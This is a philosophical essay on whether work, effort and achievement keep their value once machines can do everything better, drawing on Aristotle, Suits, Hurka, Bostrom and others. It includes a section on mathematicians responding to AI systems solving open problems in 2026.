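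Aristotle would not have concluded that slavery was wrong even if shuttles could weave by themselves, because he had a separate argument for slavery that didn't depend on a need for labor. He argued that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reason but cannot exercise it for themselves, and that such people are better off with a master.

### Marx, Arendt and Pieper

Later writers on work often disagree about which activity should have the place Aristotle gave to reason. Karl Marx gave it to production. In his manuscripts of 1844, he wrote that bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need, while people produce even when they need nothing, and only then produce in the full sense. He argued that factory workers are alienated, or cut off from part of their own nature, when they must make what someone else has chosen or go hungry.

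Marx quoted the passage about the shuttles in *Capital* (1867) and remarked bitterly that the ancients had failed to see that machinery is the surest way to lengthen the working day. He thought machines could free people only if workers were no longer at the mercy of the machines' owners. He expected people to stay active even then, and his example of free labor was composing music, which he said takes the most intense exertion. A composer needs to make something even if she has no employer, and on Marx's view a life spent only listening would leave many of her abilities unused.

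Other philosophers reject the special place this gives to creative labor. Arneson (1998), in *Work, philosophy of*, describes critics who count self-expression as one benefit of work among several, along with good pay, friendly company and the satisfaction of supporting oneself, and who see no reason why it should always come first. If they are right, someone who takes a dull job because she likes the people there isn't acting against her nature.

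Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, thought Marx had contradicted himself by defining people as laborers and then promising to free them from labor. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished three activities. Labor, such as cooking dinner, meets the body's needs and is never finished. Work makes lasting things, such as a table. Action is what people say and do among their equals, above all in politics. She believed modern people had come to see nearly everything, even the office of a president, as a job that keeps society alive.

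Arendt therefore feared automation. She foresaw "a society of laborers without labor", whose members would be freed from the only activity they had left, having forgotten the higher ones that make such freedom worth having. She expected them to spend their free time consuming. She blamed history more than human nature, which leaves room for people to learn action again. But she drew her forecast from the history of ideas and offered little evidence about what people do with free time.

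Josef Pieper, a German Catholic philosopher, published his defense of leisure in 1948, when his country was rebuilding its bombed cities, and he knew it was an odd time to praise leisure. He criticized a world of "total work", in which people value everything by its usefulness. Even a holiday is part of work there, because its purpose is to send the worker back refreshed. For Pieper, leisure is an attitude of calm attention in which a person receives the world instead of trying to master it. He thought that someone who never stops working may be guilty of sloth, which medieval writers understood as a refusal to be at peace with oneself and with God.

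Pieper went further than Aristotle in basing leisure on religion. The essay *Cult* stresses that his German title means "Leisure and Worship", and that his main aim was to root both leisure and culture in divine worship. He thought that the religious feast is the model of leisure, because people who celebrate one affirm that the world is good. Readers without his faith can accept much of what he wrote about paying attention to something for its own sake, as a birdwatcher might, but they will find it harder to accept that leisure decays without worship. With or without the religious claim, machines don't threaten leisure, but they can't supply it, since a person may have every day free and still be restless.

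### MacIntyre's practices

Alasdair MacIntyre, the philosopher who did most to revive Aristotle's ethics in the late twentieth century, wrote about practices in *After Virtue* (1981) instead of choosing a single highest activity. As Mardosas explains, a practice is an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people extend their abilities. MacIntyre's examples include farming, medicine, painting and football. Each practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it. Money and fame are external goods, because people can always get them in other ways.

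MacIntyre illustrated the difference with a child who learns chess because an adult pays him in candy. As long as he wants only the candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he comes to care about the skill and imagination particular to chess, cheating would defeat only himself. MacIntyre argued that people need honesty, justice and courage to gain such goods, since they have to accept criticism and give others the credit they deserve. Any practice therefore calls for these virtues, whether or not it is paid.

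Mardosas uses this idea to settle a dispute between two groups of writers. Some, such as the philosopher Andrea Veltman, think there is little chance of living well without meaningful work. Post-work writers such as Kathi Weeks reply that even the best job is a problem when it takes up most of a life. Mardosas points out that post-work writers hardly ever cite Aristotle, though he seems a natural ally. On the account Mardosas prefers, a doctor and an amateur painter can both flourish, and whether anyone pays them is secondary.

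Practices differ in how well they would survive automation. Mardosas borrows Matthew Sinnicks's distinction between practices that serve a community's needs, such as care work, and those that people pursue mainly for excellence, such as the arts and sports. Care work can be tedious, and much of its point is that somebody needs it. If machines met that need, people would still play in string quartets but might lose some of their reason to work night shifts at a hospice. It is a further question whether playing in a quartet would keep its value if machines played better.

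### What jobs provide besides money

Gheaus and Herzog (2016), in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, define the goods of work as benefits that money can't buy and that people enjoy mostly or only in the context of work. They list four: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. A person can have some of these without the others. Gheaus and Herzog give the example of the young Marx, who was working through complicated ideas but was lonely, unrecognized and unsure that he was contributing anything. A lonely gravedigger may know that her work is useful but lack the other three goods. Some bankers before the 2008 crash may have had those three without doing society any good.

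The two philosophers call paid work a "privileged context" for these goods, mainly because most people have to work for a living and have few hours left to find the goods elsewhere. They note that this argument holds for societies "without an unconditional income". Gheaus makes a similar point in *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, writing that redistributing money will not, "as things stand", give most people a decent chance at these goods. If nobody had to work, much of this reason for looking to jobs would disappear, and people's access to each good would depend on what else could provide it.

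Excellence takes years of practice, and usually teachers and colleagues who can recognize good work. Jobs now pay for much of this, but excellence doesn't require a labor market. A violin maker without customers would have time to perfect her craft, but she would still need a workshop and someone to train her.

Community doesn't require a job either. Gheaus and Herzog mention hobbies and civic groups as alternatives, but add that people who work together have the particular experience of accomplishing something jointly. Villagers who restore their church tower together have that experience too. But a job brings people together every weekday, even when they don't feel like coming, whereas volunteers can stay home.

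Social contribution requires that somebody benefits, whether or not they pay. Gheaus and Herzog point out that a lot of care work is already unpaid. So this good would survive the end of jobs, but it might not survive the deep redundancy that Bostrom describes, in which machines would also give better care than people. It may also depend on the giver's attitude. The central argument of *Good Work* is that contributing makes work good for people only if they care about doing good for others.

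Recognition is the good most closely tied to the market. When a stranger buys a chair, the carpenter knows that someone with no reason to flatter him wanted it, while praise from his sister is less reliable. But prizes, votes and the respect of fellow enthusiasts also come from people who could have withheld them. The loss of respect that Scripter expects in a divided society would probably be smaller if most of a jobless person's neighbors had no job either.

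The wage is therefore the only benefit of a job that by definition requires a labor market. The other benefits require institutions, and the workplace is the only institution many adults belong to.

### Did the ideal depend on slavery?

Russell suspected that the powerful praised hard work for their own benefit, and a critic can raise the same suspicion about Aristotle's praise of leisure. Aristotle wrote for men who owned land and slaves, and he concluded that the best life was one that only such men could lead. He knew that people objected to slavery, because he reports that some of his contemporaries thought it unjust and contrary to nature. He also advised masters always to hold out freedom to their slaves as a reward, which makes little sense if slaves are naturally unfit for freedom, as he claimed.

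Modern Aristotelians reply that they can keep Aristotle's account of flourishing while rejecting his view of who can flourish. Mardosas cites medieval followers of Aristotle who argued that workers should take part in politics because they exercise practical judgment and contribute to the common good. If machines did the work that slaves did, everyone could have the leisure that Aristotle reserved for a few. He wrote that a city is happy only if all its citizens are, and only his prejudice excluded weavers from citizenship.

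This reply supports the value of leisure better than it supports Aristotle's ranking of philosophers far above craftsmen, because people who never had to make anything would naturally find useful work undignified. A reader can accept that leisure is the point of work and still doubt that contemplation is better than building a boat. The reply also assumes that everyone shares in what the machines produce. If a few people owned all the machines and the rest had to beg from them, leisure would again belong to a privileged class.

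### Would most people use leisure well?

The other main objection is that most people, given free time, would spend it on pastimes. Aristotle partly agreed, calling the mass of mankind "quite slavish in their tastes". He thought no better of the powerful, who kept witty companions and spent their leisure on amusements. So he can't have believed that wealth and free time are enough for a good life.

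Aristotle answered that people use leisure badly because nobody has taught them to use it well. The Spartans trained all their lives for war and won an empire, but they did not know how to live in peace. He compared states like theirs to unused iron that loses its edge, and he blamed the lawgiver. On this view, Keynes's idle rich were badly educated, and their boredom is weak evidence of what people are capable of. How people with jobs spend their evenings is weak evidence too, since tired people need rest, and Gheaus and Herzog note that some jobs leave people too exhausted for any longer activity.

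This answer is convenient because a defender of leisure could blame any failure on bad schooling. Testing it would require a society that had educated its people for leisure and then given them plenty of it. Aristotle knew of no such society. He thought Sparta was almost the only state whose lawgiver had paid attention to how people were brought up, and Sparta had trained them for the wrong thing. How people without paid work spend their time today is at least partial evidence, though few of them had the kind of education he wanted.

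### Education for leisure

Aristotle wanted education to be public, the same for every citizen, and to start with habits. He compared virtue to a craft, because people become builders by building and become just by doing just acts. The habits they form when young therefore make "all the difference." Reasoning comes later, and he doubted that it could do much for someone without good habits. He thought children should learn useful things such as reading and writing, but that always looking for usefulness does not suit a free mind.

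Music was Aristotle's main example of a subject that people learn for leisure. He considered the objection that children don't need to learn to play because they can listen to professionals, who play better, as the kings of Persia did. The same objection could be made today about computers that play the piano. Aristotle replied that playing an instrument affects a person's character, and that people who have never performed find it hard to judge a performance. He added that children need something to do, and praised the inventor of the rattle for keeping them from breaking things around the house. But he thought they should stop well short of professional skill, and he banned the flute partly because it requires too much skill.

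A school on these lines would differ from most schools today, which prepare pupils for jobs much as Sparta prepared its pupils for battle. Pupils would still learn to read and calculate, but they would also spend years studying music, science or argument for its own sake. They would practice moderation too, which Aristotle thought people need most when they have plenty. Modern Aristotelians would drop his ban on excelling and probably add a craft. Aristotle also said that citizens belong to the state, which should shape their habits by law. Many people who share his view of leisure would refuse to give a government that power.

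Such an education would have to begin well before the jobs disappeared and continue into adulthood. Dimić (2023) argues that education in the *Politics* means more than educating the young. Aristotle thought that adults also need to keep practicing good habits, and that argument alone rarely changes a settled character. That is discouraging for a man who loses his job at fifty-five after a lifetime of training for it. A choir or a boatbuilding club might help him more than a lecture on the good life, because it would give him something to practice and people to practice it with.

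## Does effort keep its value when a machine could do better?

A boatbuilding club gives its members something to practice, but for most of history people built boats because somebody had to cross the water. If a machine can build a better boat in an afternoon, nobody needs the club's boats to get across. The effort of building them then keeps its value only if it was also worth making for some other reason.

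In ordinary work, the value of the effort is hard to separate from the value of the result. Philosophers have therefore looked at marathons, chess and mountaineering, where nobody needs the result.

### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, as she summarizes it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016). An acorn's growth into an oak is not an achievement because it involves no struggle. Difficulty depends on who is trying, so tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

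Competence rules out people who reach a goal without understanding what they are doing. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), gives the example of a lottery winner. She helped bring about her extremely unlikely win by buying the ticket, but she used no skill. Bradford does allow for a good deal of luck. The scientists who developed penicillin had plenty of it and still deserve the credit.

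An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worth nothing. Paula Radcliffe ran a marathon in record time, and Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay climbed Everest, but crossing a finish line or standing on a summit has no value in itself. If that is right, a machine cannot destroy an achievement's value just by making its product easy to obtain.

Bradford argues that difficulty can be good, even though people usually try to avoid it, because difficult activity exercises the will. Perfectionists hold that a good life develops certain human capacities, and Bradford adds the will to the usual list. Competent activity exercises another of these capacities, reason.

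A machine does not lessen an achievement if the person doesn't use it. A climber who takes a helicopter to the summit has achieved little, but the climb is just as hard on foot when a helicopter is available. Likewise, a novelist who writes every sentence herself achieves as much as she would have before AI.

If she uses AI, the answer depends on what it does for her. A spelling checker leaves nearly all the difficulty in place. If a model invents the plot and writes the prose, she ends up with a novel, but the process was easy and the competence was mostly not hers. If she instead steers the model through two hundred drafts and rejects most of them for good reasons, she has achieved something, though her work resembles a film director's more than a novelist's. AI could also make some achievements possible for the first time, such as a symphony by someone who cannot read music.

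The obvious objection is that this theory makes too many things worthwhile. Washing your clothes on a washboard would be difficult, but nobody seems to have a reason to start. Bradford replies that people already choose this kind of needless difficulty when they bake bread or brew beer at home, though they could easily buy better. She says they don't wash their clothes by hand because they have more valuable achievements to pursue. That reply is weaker in a world of deep redundancy, where nearly all practical effort is unnecessary, because many of those other achievements would be gone. She could still say that playing the cello exercises more of a person's reason than doing laundry does.

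### A utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue, the philosopher Bernard Suits defended the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer while the ant works. He claimed that playing games is the ideal of human existence.

Suits first had to say what a game is, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had thought nobody could do. According to Suits, a game has a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. A game also has rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching the goal, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. The players accept those rules because doing so makes the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is also using an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he would use the machine if he could. Suits summarizes playing a game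 as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The sport scholars Carlson and Bolt describe two characters Suits did not count as players. The cheat wants to reach the goal and ignores the rules. The trifler obeys the rules but doesn't try to win, like a teenager who takes his turn at a board game while texting.

Suits then imagined a utopia in which computers provide whatever anyone wants, instantly and effortlessly. Someone there who spends all day cooking a five-course dinner could get the same dinner by pressing a button. She has chosen a less efficient method for its own sake, so her cooking is a game. One of Suits's characters could order houses telepathically but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. By this definition, nearly all effort in utopia would be play.

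That still doesn't explain why games should be better than lying in the sun or reading a novel, which people in utopia could also do. As Carlson and Bolt report, the philosopher Scott Kretchmar complained that Suits never seriously defended this part of his vision. Others have tried to defend it. Deborah Vossen suspects that newcomers to utopia would travel, loaf and dance until they got tired of it, and then turn to games, which stay interesting for longer. Doug McLaughlin thinks that people need problems of just the right difficulty, and that only games would supply them.

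Both arguments are guesses about how people would behave, and they fit some temperaments better than others. Even if everyone in utopia did end up playing games, that would not show that games are the highest good, because people might play them only for lack of anything else to do, like a prisoner who has only a chessboard.

### Why games might be good anyway

In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka and Tasioulas debate what makes games valuable. Hurka rejects the claim that games are the supreme good. He argues that playing a good game is one good among others, because good games are difficult and difficult activities are good in themselves.

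Hurka offers a simple model of this. Suppose a woman stages a play. To do so she must build a set and rehearse a cast, and each of those requires two smaller tasks, making seven goals in all. Each goal earns one point, plus one for every other goal she reached as a means to it. The four small tasks score one each, the set and the cast score three each, and the play scores seven, for a total of seventeen. Seven unrelated tasks would score only seven. Complexity therefore adds value in this model, and it also makes activities harder, because more can go wrong and people have to keep more in mind. Points also depend on success, so if bad luck stops the play from opening, she loses its seven points.

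He finds a further good in the player's attitude. If difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is good too, just as it is good to take pleasure in another person's happiness. An amateur golfer who enjoys the game because it is hard therefore has both goods, while a professional who plays purely for money has only the difficulty.

Tasioulas replies that play, not achievement, is the main good in games. The difference matters once machines are better at everything. On his view, two clumsy tennis players who have a wonderful time already have the best thing tennis offers, even though they have achieved very little. *Games and the Good Life* defends a position that includes both values. This seems sensible, since people give up tennis when it stops being fun and also when it stops being a challenge.

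### The objection that invented games lack seriousness

Many people will feel that a game invented to give them something to do cannot make a whole life worthwhile. Suits raised this worry himself near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the hero has a vision of people in utopia who decide that life isn't worth living unless they are useful. Some persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They ban the machines, and eventually everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games. A Research Outreach (2020) article on Vossen's work describes the choice in the vision as "oblivion or delusion".

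Suits didn't refute the vision, but he had an answer to boredom. The games would have to be magnificent and absorb as much energy as people now spend making a living. He wanted people to start inventing them early, as ants store food for the winter. Danaher points out on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that this leaves it unclear whether Suits was predicting a future that would arrive anyway or recommending one. If he was recommending it, he needed to show that people would be right to want it, and better games would not convince someone who objects to them because they are games.

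Suits could add that players are often completely serious. A chess player whose king is in danger is really worried, and someone who doesn't try to win spoils the game for everyone else. But a player can be serious during a game without thinking the game is worth devoting a life to.

In reply to the objection, Hurka argues that a trivial goal doesn't make the pursuit trivial. He sees no reason to believe Aristotle's assumption that an activity aimed at a product must get its value from that product. But he concedes that a pursuit with a trivial goal lacks something. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed. A game can't add that kind of value to a life, which is why people admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela.

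People in Suits's utopia could do everything farmers and doctors do, but the people they helped could have got the same food or cure by pressing a button. Hurka concludes that utopia would lack the good of producing something valuable that would not otherwise exist, though it could still be the better world overall. G. E. Moore had made a similar point about compassion for real pain, which is good but would have no place in the best possible world.

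In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, the biologist and writer Teslo (2026) argues instead that curing disease would not be worth it if it meant a permanent "deprecation" of most people's existence. As a claim about achievement alone, this is hard to accept, because a doctor who would rather have patients to cure than see everyone healthy misunderstands the purpose of medicine. But Teslo also worries about people losing status and control over their lives. Hurka's argument doesn't address that concern, since people could all be excellent chess players and still have no say over their lives.

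### The achievement gap

Suits and Hurka were thinking about perfect worlds, but a version of the problem arises much sooner, in ordinary workplaces. Danaher and his fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that automation threatens meaningful work by leaving people with less to achieve at work. Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that they call the result an "achievement gap".

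Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by how valuable its result is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort or time they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. Unlike Bradford, they therefore think a worker can achieve less even when the job stays just as hard. A warehouse worker may be exhausted after running all day, but an algorithm planned the route. People who maintain the machines are like a touring band's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform in it. Supervisors keep more of the credit, but less when a system finds solutions that even its designers didn't expect.

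Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even as the number one he would no longer be at the top. Suits's and Hurka's accounts don't explain why he stopped, because the game was as difficult as ever and he could still play other people. He seems to have wanted to be the best player, human or machine, and a stronger program can make that impossible without changing the game.

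Scripter separates the weak claim that such gaps may appear from the stronger claim that people will achieve less overall. The weak claim is easy to believe, but the stronger one is much harder to show, because a radiologist who no longer reads scans might spend the time on difficult conversations with patients. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people could look for achievement in teams or outside work, though they acknowledge that machines can outdo people at hobbies too.

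### Danaher's two utopias

Danaher took up that problem in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that most jobs are bad for people and that losing them would be welcome. But he worries that machines could also cut the link between human effort and everything else that matters, such as scientific discovery or fighting poverty. He considers two ways of living with this.

In a cyborg utopia, people merge with technology, for example through brain implants, so that they can keep up with machines and continue solving real problems. In a virtual utopia, they leave those problems to machines and spend their time on games and other low-stakes pursuits. The term "virtual" is slightly misleading, because these pursuits, such as playing in a village chess club, don't have to involve virtual reality.

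Danaher prefers the virtual utopia to the cyborg one because upgraded people might stay trapped in the competition that makes work unpleasant, and the upgrades may be a long way off or change people in ways they would regret. Players in a virtual utopia can develop real skill, make real friends and treat one another well or badly. His case is strongest for people who already live for their hobbies, and weaker for someone who wants to end malaria, who would have to become a cyborg or watch a machine do it.

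Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks these worries start from too flattering a picture of work. He thinks only a minority find their work meaningful, and many of the rest mainly enjoy the company of others. He suggests that an improved village life could provide that company without the tedium, and that new meanings always appear as old ones fade. But people who do find their work meaningful would still lose something, even if most of their neighbors were better off.

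### Bostrom on what would be left

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* starts from harsher assumptions than Danaher's book. The technology he imagines does all useful work better than people and can also reshape human minds and bodies. People could then get rid of boredom without finding anything interesting to do, and acquire skills without practicing. Even some of the effort that survives in Suits's utopia would become unnecessary, since a golfer could be given a perfect swing.

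Bostrom thinks some purposes would survive, mostly those built on activities that require a particular person, or at least a human, to do them. If a woman promised her dying mother that she would tend the grave herself, a robot gardener cannot keep the promise for her. People who want to honor a tradition have to take part in it, and a congregation might insist on a human priest. These purposes depend on people continuing to care who does what, so they are safest in communities with strong customs.

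People could also create purposes. Someone can adopt a goal just to have something to aim at, and define it so that only her unaided effort counts, as climbers do. But she can drop such a goal as soon as it becomes unpleasant. Bostrom suggests that people might use technology to bind themselves to their goals, or give each other purposes. If a man sincerely wants his sister to finish a marathon without help, his wish gives her a reason to run that she didn't invent, and a machine can't fulfill that wish for her.

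Yet Bostrom puts pleasure ahead of purpose in his case for utopia. He believes critics dismiss pleasure too quickly because they judge an imagined future as if they were watching a film. A safe, contented life makes a dull story, but that doesn't make it worse for the person living it. If people in utopia felt far better every day than anyone does now, that alone would be a very large good.

Next he adds what he calls the texture of experience. The pleasure could be joy in a piece of music, in understanding how stars form or in being with a loved one, rather than a blank buzz like a drug's. He then adds activities that people do for their own sake, then invented purposes, and finally people's ties to their culture and to one another. Because of this ordering, he doesn't have to prove that invented purposes are as good as real ones. If they turned out to be a poor substitute, the pleasure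 and its texture would still be there.

The argument will not persuade someone who thinks joy is worth little unless the person has earned it or is in touch with something real. Hurka, for instance, values achievement partly because it connects people to reality. They would lack that connection on Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which gives them the experience of doing things they never do.

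### A mathematician in late 2026

Mathematicians now face a version of this problem in their careers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. Levent Alpöge, working with internal models at Anthropic, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem of all, on November 20.

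In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote in the following days. One of them, Xiaolei Wu, looked at the release's section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field.

Imagine a group theorist who has spent eight years on one of those problems. She has a salary, at least for now, so the question is what her effort is still worth.

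If a model solves a mathematician's problem before she does, she loses the chance to be the first to solve it. She could still look for her own proof without reading the solution. By Bradford's standard this would be as great an achievement, since it would be just as difficult and take just as much competence. For Suits, she would be playing a game with a rule against asking the model, but she would also look a little like the people in his hero's vision, who work on solved problems and tell themselves that it matters. djbinder compares her with professional Go players, who can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become. A theorem, however, can be proved for the first time only once. Hurka would say that her proof keeps the value of a complex, difficult process but lacks the value of adding to human knowledge.

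Some of her past contribution remains. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, found his favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He didn't solve either problem, but he helped make both solutions possible. Whether future mathematicians can contribute in this way depends on whether models will still need human ideas.

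Choosing problems might seem a safer role for mathematicians than proving theorems. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians have always decided which theorems matter, and that a machine cannot decide what matters to them. If someone discovered how to make gold, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. Mathematicians may likewise stop valuing a proof just for being a proof.

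His argument doesn't depend on what models are bad at, because even if a model predicted mathematicians' interests perfectly, those interests would still be theirs. That is an advantage, since Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, warns his colleagues against retreating to skills the machines still lack. But deciding what is interesting takes up much less of a person's life than spending eight years trying to prove it.

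Of the things people gain from effort, understanding best keeps its value when a machine could do better. Litt imagines a machine that answers the deepest open questions and explains the answers beautifully. Such a machine would not in itself produce any human understanding of them. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Hurka's model of achievement has a counterpart for knowledge that supports this view. In it, a person who sees how one principle explains two others, each of which explains two particular facts, has seventeen points' worth of knowledge, while someone who has memorized seven unconnected facts has seven. The group theorist can still make such connections, and after eight years she is better placed than almost anyone to enjoy them.

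A mathematician who reads a machine's proof may get less achievement out of it than from proving the result herself. Bradford could count mastering a hard proof as an achievement because it is difficult, but it becomes easier the better the machine explains it. Not every mathematician did mathematics for the understanding, either. Litt says the field has no consensus about its goals, and that some of his colleagues simply want to solve problems. Nicholas Williams wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that the end goal must always be human understanding, but also that the situation feels sad for those who like solving problems.

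Her understanding might also remain useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who absorbed all the new ideas could do many new things with them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI too. Braverman argues that people cannot govern a world run by machines if everyone defers blindly to what the machines produce, so he wants mathematically trained people throughout government and industry. This gives her effort a practical purpose for as long as humans mean to stay in charge. It also exposes a gap in Danaher's virtual utopia, where some people would still have to oversee the machines while everyone else played.

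Teaching could suffer even if the teacher is good at it. One contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection worries most about the next generation, because mastering mathematics takes years and bright young people may no longer have a reason to put in that time. Braverman's plan depends on those people, because he thinks a community can judge what matters only when many of its members are doing the work. He estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians.

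Mathematicians used to earn recognition mainly by solving open problems. In the same collection, Henry Wilton describes these problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He writes that the problems have the value mathematicians gave them, which is close to what Carlson and Bolt say about games. Mathematicians can therefore create another measure of progress. But spectators can watch a Go player choose her moves, while readers can't tell from a finished proof who found it. To honor unaided work, mathematicians may need to hold supervised contests or give more credit for what a person can explain at a blackboard.

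Bostrom would tell her that how she feels about the new proofs matters. If they delight her, that delight has value whoever found them, and it has the rich texture he cares about. She could also look for a shorter proof because a friend would love to see one from her. Danaher's cyborg would instead want an upgrade and another open problem. Which advice she should take depends partly on what she wanted during those eight years. She may find that she never had to decide whether she wanted to know the answer or to be the one who found it.

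### Reading to a child

When a father reads his daughter a bedtime story, part of what she enjoys is that he is spending the evening with her. A machine could do all the voices and never skip a page, and it may be better at teaching her new words or getting her to sleep, but it could not give her his company. This differs from proving a theorem, where the result is the same whoever proves it.

The value of a father reading to his daughter has little to do with difficulty. He would not give her more by choosing a book in a language he can barely read. Bradford rightly counts raising a family as an achievement because it is hard, but that doesn't explain why the daughter wants her father there on an evening when reading is easy. This value also differs somewhat from the internal goods of MacIntyre's practices, which people get by taking part themselves, because here the listener is the one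 who benefits.

Many other things people do for each other work this way. A machine can write an apology, but it is worth nothing unless the person who did the harm means it, and a friend who sends a robot to a funeral has not attended. Most paid work is different, since a passenger on the way to the airport mainly wants to catch the plane. Effort therefore keeps its value much better in relationships than in careers.

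Some jobs combine tasks a machine could do with others that depend on a particular person. Litt hopes that students will go on knocking on professors' doors to chat about mathematics. A student could ask a machine to explain a proof, but would have to ask the professor what she loves about it.

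## Would a life of pleasure or satisfied desire need work?

A hedonist would say that a bedtime story is good for the father and daughter because they enjoy it, and would judge work the same way. On this view, someone who could have the same feelings without working would lose nothing by stopping. A desire theorist would say that work matters to a person's life exactly as much as that person wants it.

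### Simple pleasures and pushpin

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the goal of life, but the pleasure he valued most was freedom from pain and worry. He thought people need food, shelter and friends, can enjoy fine cooking without needing it, and gain nothing from the empty desire for fame or unlimited wealth. Bread and water give great pleasure to a hungry person, and he once asked a friend for a little pot of cheese so he could feast when he liked. A person with such modest desires doesn't have to work much to satisfy them.

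Epicurus would probably have said that machines solve a problem most people could have reduced by wanting less. Machines could end the fear of going hungry, but they would do nothing about the fear of death, which he thought ruined more lives, or about the wish to outdo other people, which Keynes thought might have no limit.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, measured pleasures mainly by how intense they are and how long they last. He wrote that, "prejudice apart", the children's game of pushpin is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable if it gives more pleasure. He added that anyone can play pushpin, while only a few enjoy poetry. He also wrote that "love of labour is a contradiction in terms", because he thought people feel only aversion to labor taken by itself.

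A hedonist can still recommend work to many people. A bored retired plumber may be happier working two days a week. Bentham also counted a pleasure's "fecundity", its tendency to lead to further pleasures, so a dull year of cello lessons can be worthwhile for the pleasure of playing over the next thirty. And a hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure will want nurses to keep working for as long as patients need them. This advice depends on facts such as how people without jobs feel from moment to moment, and a hedonist would have no reason to prefer plumbing if a game like pushpin cured the plumber's boredom just as well.

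### Mill's judges

The essayist Thomas Carlyle called this the philosophy of swine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a soul that must choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's way of counting, a long enough oyster life would be the better choice, but many people would refuse it however long it lasted.

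John Stuart Mill answered in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the higher pleasure, even if it comes with more discontent.

This test may give effort a role again. Almost anyone can enjoy a quiz show straight away, but learning to enjoy a late Beethoven quartet can take years, so a person has to make an effort to qualify as a judge. Effort is then a means to the pleasure and not part of it, and a machine that could train the ear overnight would make it unnecessary. The case for effort is stronger if the judges prefer pleasures that consist in trying. Someone who has both solved hard puzzles and read the answers at the back of the book may insist that solving is better, and a machine can't give her that pleasure by solving the puzzle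 for her.

None of this is a strong reason to think people need paid work. Mill himself answered Carlyle's "gospel of work" in 1850 with a "gospel of leisure", arguing that people cannot develop their finer qualities if labor fills their lives.

People who know both higher and lower pleasures often choose the lower, such as watching a quiz show. Mill replied that the capacity for nobler feelings is fragile, and that people lose it when their jobs leave them no time to use it. This is plausible for tired workers, but it also lets him dismiss anyone who prefers the lower pleasure. People who prefer the higher pleasures are biased too, since someone who spent ten years learning Greek will not readily admit that going to the pub would have been more enjoyable. Critics add that if nobility makes a pleasure better without making it more pleasant, then Mill is no longer a hedonist.

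### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the most famous objection to hedonism. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and not remember entering. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

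As an argument against hedonism, it runs roughly like this:

1. If hedonism is true, a more pleasant life on the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant life off it.
2. Most people would refuse the machine, even after setting aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation for this is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for so many people valuing it is that contact with reality really is good for them.
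5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for a person, and hedonism is false.

If Nozick is right, people who stop doing things in the world when labor ends can lose something, even if they feel as good as before. Otherwise, anything that feels as good as work can replace it.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality over the machine. Most of the other experiments have tested why people refuse the machine.

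In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to decide whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when told nothing about the life outside, 13% when it meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. He argued that this bias would also explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, so their refusal is no evidence that they value reality.

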